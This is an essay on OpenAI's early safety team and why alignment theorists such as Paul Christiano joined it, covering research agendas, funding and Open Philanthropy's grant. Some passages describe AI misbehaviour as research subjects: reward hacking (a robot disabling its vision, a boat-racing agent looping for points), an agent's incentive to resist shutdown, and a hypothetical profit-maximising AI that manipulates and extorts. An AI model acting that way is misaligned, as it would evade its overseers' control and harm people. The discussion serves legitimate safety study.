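# OpenAI's early safety team, 2016–2020, and why alignment theorists joined it

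## Alignment research before 2017 and how OpenAI's safety team began

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence laboratory in San Francisco. Between 2016 and 2020 it built up a small safety team to work on preventing AI systems from causing unintended harm. Much of the team's work was on alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their developers or users want. Most people who had worked on alignment before then wrote theory, usually at a university or a small nonprofit institute. Some of them moved to OpenAI, and Paul Christiano is the best known. Their reasons bear on whether alignment theorists need something that only a laboratory training AI systems can offer, or whether OpenAI was just a congenial place to do work they could have done elsewhere.

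### Neural networks, rewards and language models

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers rather than on rules that someone wrote, as in an ordinary program. Engineers train it by giving it examples, measuring how wrong its answers are, and adjusting the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the network can recognise speech or label photographs, but its makers usually cannot explain why it gives a particular answer.

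Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, that takes actions, observes the results and receives a numerical reward. Training makes the actions that led to high rewards more frequent. The reward function is the rule that calculates the reward, and in most early work a programmer wrote it by hand. In a podcast interview, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), the safety team's first leader, Dario Amodei, gave chess as an example of a task for which this is easy. A short script can check for checkmate, so an agent can practise over millions of games with nobody watching. Nobody can write an equally short script to judge whether an agent is holding a good conversation. A programmer who tries will leave things out or make mistakes, and training will then push the agent towards whatever the script actually rewards.

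A language model is a neural network that predicts how a passage continues by assigning a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. A program can write new text by repeatedly picking one, adding it to the passage and running the model again. Language models were still weak in 2016 and became central to the safety team's work only near the end of the decade.

### The field around 2015

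Few people worked on alignment in 2015. Some were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, founded in 2000. Others were at the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom had written *Superintelligence* (2014), about the danger from machines far more intelligent than people. A few worked at other universities, including a group at the University of California, Berkeley, that was working out the mathematics of a game in which a machine helps a person pursue goals that only the person knows at the start.

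*Utility Indifference* (2010), a technical report by Stuart Armstrong of the Oxford institute, illustrates the theory. An agent that maximises a score has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it will score nothing afterwards. Armstrong proposed adding a correction to the score so that the agent expects the same total whether or not someone presses the switch. It then has no reason to guard the switch or to press it. Working this out takes definitions and algebra, but no data and hardly any computing, so the author's employer matters little.

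Interest was growing, and a 2015 open letter calling for research on how to gain AI's benefits and avoid its pitfalls drew about 8,600 signatures. But there was a gap between the theorists and the people who built AI systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described MIRI's work as relatively philosophical and noted that it had not yet focused much on applications to modern machine learning.

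Amodei had followed this work for some time and was not happy with it. People discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match humans across most kinds of thinking, as an abstract entity with a utility function and incentives. Amodei told Wiblin that these discussions rested on many hidden assumptions and gave researchers little to act on. A theorist could fairly reply that such machines did not exist, so abstraction was the only way to study them. Amodei instead looked for present-day problems with the same structure that he could experiment on.

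Amodei's own example came from speech recognition. A network trained on 10,000 hours of American speech transcribes an American speaker almost perfectly but does terribly, without any warning, on someone with a British or Indian accent. He thought there ought to be general principles for preventing such silent failures, and that very few people were looking for them.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

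In June 2016 Amodei and five co-authors turned this view into a research agenda. Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, Christiano at UC Berkeley, and John Schulman at OpenAI. They focused on accidents, which they defined as unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They thought people could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligent machines, and they worried that extreme scenarios led to imprecise speculation.

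They used a fictional office-cleaning robot to illustrate five problems:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward for an environment free of messes, so it disables its own vision and finds none.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw out sweet wrappers and put aside a stray phone. It could ask people whether they have lost anything, but it cannot keep asking.
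- Safe exploration: the robot should try out different ways of mopping, without ever trying a wet mop on an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: the robot learns its habits in an office and then has to work on a factory floor, where they may be dangerous.

Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective. Scalable oversight is a problem even when the designer knows the right objective, because checking whether the system meets it takes a lot of time or effort. Safe exploration and distributional shift are problems with how the system learns, and can arise even with a correct objective. The term "scalable oversight" later widened to cover methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot judge unaided, which describes much of what Christiano and Geoffrey Irving went on to do at OpenAI.

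An example about a vase shows how Amodei and colleagues wanted people to work. A robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can subtract some reward for a broken vase, but nobody can list everything else in the room that the robot could break. The designer might instead penalise change in general, by subtracting a penalty that grows with the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the room's current state, sᵢ, and its starting state, s₀. This also fails, because the robot then has a reason to resist every change, including changes that people make.

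A better baseline is the room as it would have been if the robot had stood still, which excludes changes the robot did not cause. But standing still can do harm, for example when the robot is halfway through carrying something heavy. One could also penalise the robot's influence, using an information-theoretic measure called "empowerment", which is roughly how precisely an agent's possible actions determine what happens next. But a button that cuts the power to a million homes can only be pressed or left alone, so it adds at most one bit of empowerment, however much damage it does. A robot penalised for influence might also destroy the vase now to lose the option of breaking it later.

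None of these proposals solves the problem, and Amodei and his co-authors did not claim otherwise. They wanted to show that a student could program each one into a small simulated world and watch how it fails. They suggested experiments for all five problems, such as training a speech system on a standard dataset and getting it to report its uncertainty accurately when the speech is noisy or accented.

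Their central claim was that researchers can study safety as ordinary machine learning, with experiments, benchmarks and results that are useful now. Amodei went further in a conversation that jefftk summarised on a personal blog (*Conversation with Dario Amodei*, 2017). He argued that safety research should be worth doing as machine learning even for someone with no interest in the long term, because that keeps it in contact with evidence. The blogger asked why anyone would need to do this work for altruistic reasons if industry wants systems that do what people intend. Amodei replied that research on safety and transparency is difficult and has more benefit in the long run than in the short run, so industry will tend to do too little of it.

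The weak point of this approach is generalizing from small systems to powerful ones. Amodei conceded to Wiblin that very capable systems almost certainly have failures of their own that the five problems do not cover, but he was less confident that anyone could identify them in advance. If the final systems turned out too different for the early work to matter, that work would still have produced some useful machine learning. This makes it a reasonable bet for an individual researcher, but it does not show that the theorists at MIRI were wrong to work on the harder failures directly.

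Researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and they thanked Google Brain for encouraging them to publish it. A grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, supported Christiano, who did a minority of his work on the paper as a contractor for Theiss Research and at OpenAI. So the turn towards ordinary machine learning did not depend on OpenAI. But the paper is a research agenda with no experimental results, and an employer's engineers and computers would start to matter when researchers ran experiments.

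### Amodei moves to OpenAI

Amodei joined OpenAI around July 2016, and OpenAI announced it in a team update that August. He had trained as a physicist and, for his PhD at Princeton, applied models from statistical physics to the brain. He then concluded that building parts of an intelligence was a better way to understand it than measuring neurons. He helped lead Deep Speech 2, a speech recognition system, at the Chinese internet company Baidu before going to Google.

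Amodei told Wiblin that he moved to OpenAI because it had a number of very talented researchers and was "a good environment in which to think about safety" alongside AI research that was already going on. He did not say that the work would have been impossible at Google.

Amodei reported a stronger institutional view at OpenAI, that people have to be at the forefront of AI to work on safety at all and that an organisation at the forefront is better placed to put safety methods into the final system. The claim about influence could be true even if the claim about research is false. In 2018, Christiano gave a good deal of weight to influence and much less to any research advantage.

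Amodei's work during his first year is some evidence for the research claim. OpenAI was building Universe, a software platform that let an agent play thousands of browser games by looking at the screen as a person does. Amodei worked on the machine-learning side and hoped to use Universe for safety experiments in which he would train an agent on one racing game, move it to another, and see what it did wrong. One boat-racing game produced a real case of reward hacking. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the designers had assumed that a player collecting points would also be racing. The agent found a small lagoon where it could circle and hit targets indefinitely, so it scored well without finishing the race.

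A theorist at a small institute would have struggled to build anything like Universe, but OpenAI released it publicly, so outsiders could use it too. The agents' many copies had to run asynchronously, which turned out to fit badly with machine-learning methods. By July 2017, OpenAI was putting less effort into the project and moving to a simpler design.

Amodei worked every day with people building AI systems, which an outsider could not have done, and he spent some of his effort persuading them about safety. He told Wiblin that most of his colleagues thought safety worth considering, but many doubted that anyone could do concrete work on it yet. Some changed their minds when they saw results, while others saw the same results as just machine learning, with no visible connection to AGI. Amodei also did some research that was not strictly about safety, partly to keep up with where the field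 was going.

### What OpenAI was, and what it could pay for

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Its application for charitable status told the US tax authority that it did not plan to play any role in developing commercial products, according to AP's *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit when the first members of the safety team joined, and it remained one until March 2019, when it announced OpenAI LP, a company inside the nonprofit that could take investors' money but capped their profits, initially at 100 times their investment.

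OpenAI was a charity with less money than people supposed. Its founders and other backers had pledged $1 billion, and Wiblin introduced it in 2017 as having that sum at its disposal. But the contributions in its tax returns for 2016, 2017 and 2018 add up to about $97 million. Open Philanthropy's recommended grant of $30 million over three years (*OpenAI general support*, 2017) was large by comparison.

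The returns also show where the money went. The 2016 figures come from the copy on Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofits' filings, and most of the 2017 and 2018 figures come from Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*.

| Year | Total spending | Pay and benefits | Cloud computing | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $11.2 million | $7.1 million | $2.3 million | 52 |
| 2017 | $28.7 million | $15.8 million | $7.9 million | about 55 (July) |
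| 2018 | $51.5 million | $15.4 million | $30.6 million | 113 |

In 2016 OpenAI spent three times as much on people as on rented computers, but in 2018 it spent twice as much on computers as on people. Some of the 2018 spending went on training a team of agents to play the video game Dota 2, which took 128,000 processors and 256 graphics chips for several weeks. An independent institute of a few theorists had nothing comparable. OpenAI was still small beside its main rival, Google's DeepMind, which spent about $442 million in 2017. OpenAI's totals cover the whole organisation and don't show the safety team's share of the computing. They stop being informative after 2018, because most of the research moved into the new company. The nonprofit itself spent only $3.3 million in 2019, according to the filings collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*.

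The best-known figures on pay come from *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations* (Metz, 2018), which drew on the 2016 tax return. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, received more than $1.9 million. Ian Goodfellow received more than $800,000 from March, and Pieter Abbeel, on leave from a professorship at Berkeley, received $425,000 from June. All three amounts include signing bonuses. Metz wrote that universities could not match salaries like these. Large technology companies could beat them because they also gave their staff stock options, which a nonprofit cannot do. Sutskever said he had turned down offers several times larger. Despite their high pay, Goodfellow went back to Google after 11 months, and Abbeel left with two colleagues to start a robotics company.

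We can't explain the theorists' moves by these numbers. A nonprofit has to name only its officers and best-paid employees, and Amodei was not among them for 2016 or 2017. In 2018, as a research director, he earned $384,167. ProPublica lists no pay for Christiano in any year. OpenAI paid some machine-learning researchers far more than a university would have, but the filings don't show what it paid its first alignment theorist or whether pay mattered to him.

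### The first members

OpenAI generously listed "building a safety team" among its accomplishments for 2016. In July 2017 Amodei told Wiblin that the team was himself and Christiano, with a third person, whom he did not name, due to start in a few weeks. OpenAI then had about 55 staff, so the safety team was less than 4% of the organisation. By a looser count, Amodei said, three or four people were doing technical safety work. That November TWIML AI's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017) introduced him as the team lead for safety research. The team worked on alignment and on robustness, which means that a system keeps working when conditions change.

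The table lists four people who worked on safety at OpenAI and are known to have been there by a specific date. Olah and Danny Hernandez may have arrived earlier than the dates shown.

| Person | At OpenAI | Came from | Training or earlier work | Type of researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Some contract work by June 2016; on the safety team by July 2017 | UC Berkeley | Theoretical computer science | Theorist |
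| Dario Amodei | From about July 2016 | Google Brain, and Baidu before that | PhD in physics, Princeton | Machine-learning researcher |
| Chris Olah | By 2019 | Google Brain | Research on how neural networks work internally | Machine-learning researcher |
| Danny Hernandez | By May 2020 | Twitch, then consulting for Open Philanthropy | Data science and forecasting | Measures progress in machine learning |

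Christiano is the only theorist of the four, although in July 2017 he made up half the team. It did not grow mainly by hiring more theorists. In *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Hernandez said that OpenAI had several safety teams by May 2020. Foresight, which consisted mostly of former physicists, measured trends in machine learning and studied how language models' performance changes with size. Clarity tried to make the inner workings of neural networks understandable. Another team worked on safe exploration, one of the five problems from 2016.

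Some of this is hard to separate from capabilities research, which mainly aims to improve what AI systems can do. A laboratory that can predict how much a larger model will improve can use that knowledge both for safety and for building the model. Hernandez accepted this, and said that better prediction made OpenAI both safer and more capable.

Christiano led the remaining team, Reflection, which worked on alignment theory. Its members studied how a system can learn well from human feedback, and the longer-term problem of keeping powerful systems in line with what people really want.

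## Paul Christiano's move from complexity theory to OpenAI

Christiano, who led the Reflection team, trained as a theoretical computer scientist. People in that field try to prove which problems computers can solve and how much time or data they need. A theorist who designs an algorithm usually wants to show that it works on every input, including the worst one an opponent could choose. In *Team update*, a notice about new staff, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman introduced Christiano as a PhD student at Berkeley who had written extensively about AI safety. Christiano had also won best paper and best student paper awards at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. The awards were for work on optimization (finding the best solution under given constraints) and online learning (making decisions while data is still arriving). According to the interviewer Daniel Filan (2021),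 Christiano finished his PhD in 2017 in learning theory, the mathematics of how programs learn from examples.

Christiano had been writing about alignment for years by then, and at first he had little hope for machine learning. In *AMA*, a 2021 online question-and-answer session, he said he had regretted nearly every time he shied away from a solution because it felt like cheating. The worst case was between 2012 and 2014, when he dismissed imitation learning (training a system to copy what a person does) and gave up on machine-learning approaches to alignment altogether. He noticed the mistake only when he tried to write down carefully why those approaches were doomed.

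Looking back, Christiano's favorite of his blog posts was about "approval-directed agents", systems that choose whatever action their overseer would approve of instead of pursuing a goal of their own. He thought in 2021 that he hadn't really understood where the difficulties were when he wrote it, but that it had set him in a much better direction. The idea is fairly close to his later work at OpenAI, which used people's approval as the signal for training a system. He taught himself machine learning over three to six months. None of this required a job in the industry, and Christiano changed his mind by writing out an argument.

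### From intern to researcher

Christiano joined OpenAI as an intern in 2016 and had become a full-time employee by January 2017. Brockman's notice had reached Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, by 25 May 2016, according to Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN*. A newsletter on the Future of Life Institute's website reported that year that he had joined as an intern. In January 2017, a second OpenAI notice with the same title, *Team update*, put the staff at 45 and listed Christiano among seven former interns who had joined full-time. By February, MIRI (2017) was calling him an OpenAI researcher. Accounts that say he joined in 2017, such as the introduction to his 2023 TIME interview, refer to the full-time job.

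Christiano had already interned at OpenAI when he decided to work there full-time. He explained his interest in machine learning in two posts, one published in November 2016, between the internship and the full-time job, and the other in February 2017, just after he started. He did not present either post as a reason for joining OpenAI, and he did not argue in them that alignment researchers should work at a laboratory, though some of his premises support that conclusion and others count against it.

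### Powerful AI from known methods

Christiano's November post was about what he called prosaic AI, which can replicate human behaviour and which developers build with existing methods, without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this at more than 10%, though he did not say it was the most likely future. He gave that estimate because he knew of no convincing argument against it, and because over the previous 30 years learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well against approaches that require an understanding of how to think.

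He expected that such a system would learn by reinforcement. In 2016 a programmer could write a reinforcement learning program that might become superhuman, given enough computing power and some tuning, but nobody could write one that would pursue what its owners wanted. Several proposals existed, but their inventors needed new ideas before they could know which experiments to run.

Christiano imagined a company with no human managers, run by a program trained with reinforcement learning to maximise profit. The program might make cheaper widgets than its competitors, but it might also manipulate people, extort money and influence government policy, because these are profitable too. The shareholders would profit as long as they controlled the computers and the reward signal, and existing laws could keep a weak program in check. Christiano doubted that the shareholders' control or the laws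 would hold once the programs became much more powerful than their owners and the police.

Christiano thought that having powerful AI in front of them might make alignment researchers several times more efficient, but that it would not supply the missing ideas. He also gave a limit on how much they could gain by waiting until they knew what powerful AI looked like. Suppose that every possible design of the final system needs a completely different approach to alignment, and that the most likely design has probability p. A researcher who picks that design today has a chance p of working on the right problem, so knowing the design in advance makes the work at most 1/p times as efficient. If p is one quarter, an hour of work after the design is known achieves no more than four hours now. Christiano thought p would not be tiny, because the details most likely to matter were large architectural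 choices, and there are relatively few of those.

Another reason to start was that powerful AI might arrive soon. He guessed that an hour of alignment work was worth perhaps ten times as much if powerful AI arrived within 15 years as if it came later. An early arrival would also make developers more likely to build it with known methods, since they would have less time to find new ones.

Some researchers at MIRI thought that nobody would be able to align prosaic AI, and that safety would first require a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that it is very hard to know a problem has no solution, because the claim covers every approach anyone might ever think of. If the MIRI researchers were right, he wanted strong evidence soon, because developers would then have to coordinate to avoid a catastrophe.

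His optimism came partly from his training. In *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an August 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he said that cleanly stated algorithms problems usually turn out to be either impossible or fairly easy. Few of them still look very hard after ten years of work, he said, though he gave factoring large numbers as an exception. He thought there was at least a one-in-three chance of solving AI safety on paper in advance. But he conceded that messier problems are more likely to need a lot of effort, and AI safety is a messy problem because it depends on what people want.

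His forecast about methods has held up much better than one would expect from the 10% figure. Nearly ten years later, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that developers use reinforcement learning to train AI agents to get as much reward as possible. He added that this creates a danger that agents will undermine human control in pursuit of misaligned goals, and that recent incidents suggested this danger was no longer just theoretical.

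None of this required a job at OpenAI. Christiano argued that alignment work could start early because existing proposals hardly depended on details that developers would learn while building powerful AI, such as the exact architecture or the tricks that make training stable. Those details are much of what a lab's staff know and outsiders don't, so if they don't matter yet, an outsider loses little by not knowing them.

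MIRI, an independent institute, was also working on the problem. Its *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a 2016 conference talk, describes a new project for the case where advanced AI has a lot in common with the machine learning of the time. MIRI and Christiano disagreed about how promising the project was, but MIRI did not need to train large models to begin it.

### Why safe AI has to compete

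In the February 2017 post, which also circulates as *Desiderata for AI alignment*, Christiano wrote that a solution should be secure, scalable and competitive. A secure solution works even in the least convenient circumstances, as if nature were an opponent, which is the theorist's worst-case standard applied to AI. A scalable solution still works when the underlying learning becomes much more powerful. He thought this probably ruled out any handwritten reward function. A competitive solution makes an aligned system as efficient and capable as the best one anyone could build by any means.

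Christiano observed that a developer can easily avoid building an unsafe AI system by building a spreadsheet instead, so the question is how much the developer has to give up for safety. By his standard, an alignment method succeeds if its extra cost, as a share of the cost of building and running the system without any attempt at alignment, falls towards zero as systems become more powerful. An overhead of 50% would be acceptable at first if it fell to 5% and later to 0.5% for stronger systems, but a constant overhead of 5% would fail.

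He had two reasons for being so strict. First, a strict standard would help keep researchers honest. They can fairly easily tell whether a method is competitive, but if it isn't, they have trouble predicting how large the handicap will be and are tempted to assume it will be small enough. Second, no developer can safely adopt an uncompetitive method alone. If aligned systems are slower or weaker, whoever accepts the largest risk will build the most efficient ones. Governments could forbid this, but Christiano thought such rules were already very hard to enforce within one country and would be harder to enforce between countries, since a country that held back its own industry could lose its lead to a less careful one. He expected society to accept some loss of performance for safety, and wanted researchers to keep that loss small so that an agreement would be easier to reach.

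In an October 2018 interview, Christiano said that competitive pressure was, in a sense, the only reason there was a problem. He then qualified this, saying that perhaps a third of the problem would remain without that pressure, because people would still want to get richer and have nicer things next year.

MIRI cared less about competitiveness. According to AI Impacts' summary of the 2019 conversation, MIRI was more willing to settle for an AI with very narrow capabilities. An institute planning for a narrow, carefully controlled system has less reason to match what commercial developers do. Christiano was planning for a world with many developers, some of them reckless, so his method had to fit the systems they were building.

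His requirements may be stricter than necessary. When Christiano republished the post in January 2019, a commenter objected that researchers might spend years trying and failing to guarantee the robustness of a system that would never have failed catastrophically in practice, and that they would find it hard to know when to give up. Christiano replied that even a failure would be useful if it explained clearly why nobody can meet the requirements, because people could then prepare for a future without a fully satisfying solution. This is a reasonable answer for a theorist, who is used to impossibility proofs, but the commenter doubted that anyone would find such a clear obstacle in such a complicated subject.

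Competitiveness is a better reason for joining a laboratory than the argument about prosaic AI. Researchers who want their methods to work with ordinary machine learning have to keep up with it, which is easier among people who practise it every day. But laboratories were publishing much of their research in 2017, so a university researcher could also keep up reasonably well. Security, by contrast, was a reason to work on theory. Christiano wrote that researchers could not establish it by experiment alone and would need argument and analysis.

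Christiano did not seem to think that all the important work belonged at places like OpenAI. One direction he recommended was amplification, which means using AI to help people make better judgments than they could unaided. He called this area almost completely empty and suggested that in the short term it might be easier to study with groups of people than with AI systems. The republished version names Ought, a nonprofit, as reasonably likely to make significant progress on it. Christiano also had a say over some funding for outside work. In *AI alignment topics*, an undated note to applicants, he wrote that he expected the money to go to topics outside the usual machine learning research paradigms or to people with unusual backgrounds.

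### Doing the research and influencing the builders

In the October 2018 interview, nearly two years after he took the full-time job, Christiano gave his fullest answer about where a safety team should be based. The interviewer asked how important it was for the best safety team to be inside the organisation with the strongest machine-learning capabilities, and Christiano said it depended on the team's purpose.

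Christiano thought location was not very important if the purpose of alignment research was to develop the technical understanding people would need to build aligned AI. Researchers needed access to machine-learning expertise, so they should work somewhere that did reasonably good machine-learning research, but it didn't have to be at the cutting edge. He thought location was quite important if the purpose was to affect how an AI project was carried out. He could see only one practical way for society's knowledge about alignment to shape a very powerful system, which was for a number of people who had made alignment their career to take part in building it.

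Christiano's description of the research itself would also fit a strong university department or an ordinary industrial laboratory, so only the argument about influence can support the claim that theorists needed to join a leading laboratory. In the same interview, he said it was not a huge deal whether people joined existing alignment projects or started new ones. He was more reluctant to see new organisations developing AI, because agreements get harder to reach as the number of developers grows.

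Even the argument about influence wasn't a reason to choose OpenAI in particular in 2017. It was a reason for alignment researchers to be at whichever organisation builds dangerous AI, at the time it builds it. Christiano hoped they wouldn't have to guess which one long in advance. They could develop the necessary understanding at any organisation that might plausibly build it, then move to the leading projects as the danger came closer, when those projects would also be trying to recruit them. In 2018 he saw little pressure yet to concentrate in one place. He put the chance that AI would make human labour obsolete at about 15% within ten years and 35% within twenty, and said he was very uncertain about both numbers.

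This plan relies on researchers recognising that the dangerous period has begun, and the leading laboratory has to be willing to take them on. A newcomer would also arrive at the busiest time, without knowing how the organisation works or having earned its engineers' trust. If that trust takes years to build, researchers do have to choose an organisation early, and some will choose the wrong one.

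### Why he stayed

Christiano's later explanation fits this worry. In 2021, a few months after leaving OpenAI, he wrote that he had spent so long there largely because he wanted to help start a team that would apply the best available alignment methods to state-of-the-art models, learn what this takes in practice, and build trust and standing with the people around it.

He gave two arguments for such teams. First, even if alignment turned out to be manageable, people might still fail by doing a poor job under pressure, and the best protection against this is a team that has already practised on real models. Second, if alignment turned out to be very hard and needed big new ideas, somebody would have to test those ideas on real systems and get developers to adopt them, and an experienced team inside a laboratory is well placed to do both.

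This is a stronger case for working inside a laboratory than anything he published when he joined. Outsiders could propose methods, but in those years they usually could not practise on a laboratory's newest models or get to know its engineers by working with them. This is a reason to have some people inside early, but it does not show that every theorist should go or that theorists are the best people for the work.

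Two years later he gave TIME a more modest account. He said that his natural advantage was in theory, and that he had done empirical work for four years in significant part because hardly anyone had developed empirical research on alignment. At OpenAI, he said, he could help it get started and do some very basic things that ought to happen. By this account, he left mainly because he wanted to return to theory.

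Both explanations date from after Christiano left OpenAI, when he knew which parts of the work had succeeded, and people tend to remember their motives as clearer than they were. The explanations are consistent with what he said in 2018, while he was there, about getting alignment researchers involved in building AI. But none of this is good evidence for what he was thinking in January 2017. His posts from that time show that he wanted methods that would work with ordinary machine learning, but contain nothing about building a team or gaining engineers' trust.

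The 2021 session also shows what OpenAI offered him that a university might not have. Christiano said he would lean away from universities for the kind of work he wanted to do, and for aligning large machine-learning systems, which benefits from resources and some connection to customers. He thought people who don't want to train students should probably work somewhere else. He had also learned how to get machine learning to work in practice, mainly by starting small and testing one assumption at a time, and then how to run a team. He thought this had made him much better at theory about machine learning because he had a sense of which assumptions were realistic, though he could have gained much of that benefit at any good machine-learning laboratory.

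Christiano said of his last months at OpenAI that he would probably have returned to theory sooner if Geoffrey Irving's departure had not left him managing the alignment team.

### Whether the builders listen

To change an AI system from inside a laboratory, alignment researchers need useful knowledge, engineers who will listen to them, and managers who will accept any resulting cost or delay. Working at the laboratory makes it easier to get the engineers to listen, but it doesn't guarantee the other two.

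Christiano's argument about competition suggests that insiders can do the most for alignment methods that a laboratory could adopt without falling behind, but might neglect because nobody has the time or skill to get them working. His fear that people would do a poor job under pressure is about this sort of method. If a method puts a developer at almost no disadvantage, the developer has little reason to refuse it, wherever its inventors work. If the disadvantage is very large, convincing one laboratory is not enough, because a less careful rival can overtake it.

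The clearest case of success is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system using people's judgments of its behaviour. In 2021, Christiano listed making RLHF more practical and getting people at OpenAI excited about it among the work he was proudest of. He also thought that if AI suddenly became dangerous, it would help that people inside the laboratories already knew the method. He had described this kind of influence in 2018, and an outside theorist would have found it harder to achieve. But RLHF also makes systems more helpful to their users, so OpenAI had its own reasons to want it. We therefore can't infer much from this case about whether a laboratory would accept a safety measure that slowed it down.

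In 2018 Christiano said that the largest uncertainty about how AI would turn out was how hard the alignment problem is, followed by how people would behave. He thought people's behaviour made more difference to the outcome than technical research done in advance. He was very unsure how much any particular developer cared about avoiding a catastrophe, or how much it would do to avoid one. In August 2019, after two and a half years of full-time work at OpenAI, he told AI Impacts that he didn't know very much about any of the relevant institutions. If he had joined OpenAI mainly to influence it, he was doing so without much idea of how it would respond.

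If the builders don't listen, the researchers' presence might even do harm. Someone at the 2021 session asked Christiano to imagine that his research had turned out to be bad for the world and to explain how. One possibility he listed was that it had given social cover to irresponsible projects that wanted to look as though they were contributing to alignment, making them harder to block. Another was that alignment techniques had brought dangerous AI sooner by making it more useful to its developers. He thought it much more important to worry that the work would make no difference. Still, a laboratory can gain respectability from its safety team whether or not it takes the team's advice, and researchers at an independent institute don't give a laboratory that respectability.

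By 2021 he also thought that outsiders could get their ideas adopted. He was setting up his own research organisation and planned to publish its ideas, talk to people at the laboratories, consult for them, and advise those pressing them to take alignment seriously. This went somewhat further than his 2018 view, when he saw no practical route except through people taking part in development. But he told TIME that his good relations with people at OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic had made it particularly easy for his organisation to test their models, although he thought the argument for testing was strong without those relationships.

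In September 2026 Christiano returned to OpenAI as a member of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. He also joined its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI. He returned to influence the company rather than to run a research programme, and the committee has formal authority that a staff researcher lacks. Christiano wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He was joining because he believed that OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it rose to the occasion.

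OpenAI had employed alignment researchers for most of the ten years before he wrote this. They may well have made it safer than it would otherwise have been, but in his view not safe enough. He asked the rest of the world to judge OpenAI and every other developer by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. He had made a related point in 2018, when he said that he could judge a colleague's integrity, but an official in China's defence establishment could not and would want to see for themselves what the firm was doing.

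## Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant and board seat

Christiano hoped to influence OpenAI by working there, and in March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large funder, tried to do so through a board seat. Holden Karnofsky, its executive director, had helped set it up to give away the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy recommended that OpenAI receive $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work jointly with one other director.

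OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support plus the partnership, which left OpenAI free to spend the $30 million on things other than safety. Open Philanthropy thought the money would probably do some good on its own, but wrote that the case for the grant depended on the partnership.

Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week for staff meetings. He expected to argue for alignment research, where there was promising work to do, and for close study of the policy problems AI might cause. He also meant to encourage high-quality basic research.

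### Why Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's argument concerned "transformative AI", its term for AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It wanted to work closely with organisations outside universities and government that were openly trying to build such AI, were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It relied largely on its technical advisers in judging that OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. Vicarious might also have qualified, but it disclosed too little about its research for Open Philanthropy to be confident.

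Open Philanthropy thought organisations like these would probably be essential for creating an environment where people could do technical safety research effectively, especially if industry became more important relative to academia. It also thought they could make work on AI risk more respectable and help shape the policy debate if transformative AI seemed close. Only the first reason concerns the research itself, and Open Philanthropy didn't explain what a company could offer a safety researcher that a university couldn't. The other two concern influence, which Christiano also considered the better reason to be at a leading laboratory.

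Open Philanthropy based the size of the grant partly on an argument about timing. It thought its work on AI risk would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that in that case OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence than any group working only on reducing risk. It also distrusted plans reaching more than ten years ahead, so it preferred a relationship that might be useful in many situations to a bet on one line of research. In general, it was willing to spend a lot for a small chance of a very large effect.

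The forecast about OpenAI was good, since OpenAI became one of the world's leading AI developers in well under 20 years. But a seat on an important board is only worth having if the director can change what the organisation does, so Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had led to concrete changes in OpenAI's activities. It intended to review the grant informally each year and in more depth after three years, when it would consider renewing it.

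At its launch, OpenAI had emphasised distributing AI broadly. Open Philanthropy thought this might reduce the risk, or might increase it, for instance if laboratories needed to keep some breakthroughs secure. By 2017 Open Philanthropy was no longer aware of any clear disagreement with OpenAI's leaders, but it would not have been surprised if one arose later.

### The much smaller grants to MIRI

Open Philanthropy was also funding MIRI, for different reasons. It wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) that it had given MIRI only $500,000 in 2016 because it was unconvinced that MIRI's approach was better than other directions in safety research. It also had trouble judging the technical quality of MIRI's results and feared that a large grant would signal a stronger endorsement than it intended.

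In October 2017 Open Philanthropy raised its support for MIRI to $3.75 million over three years. A highly regarded machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical overall, but it now saw a much stronger case that MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made several other grants in the field by then, so it worried less about what a larger one would signal.

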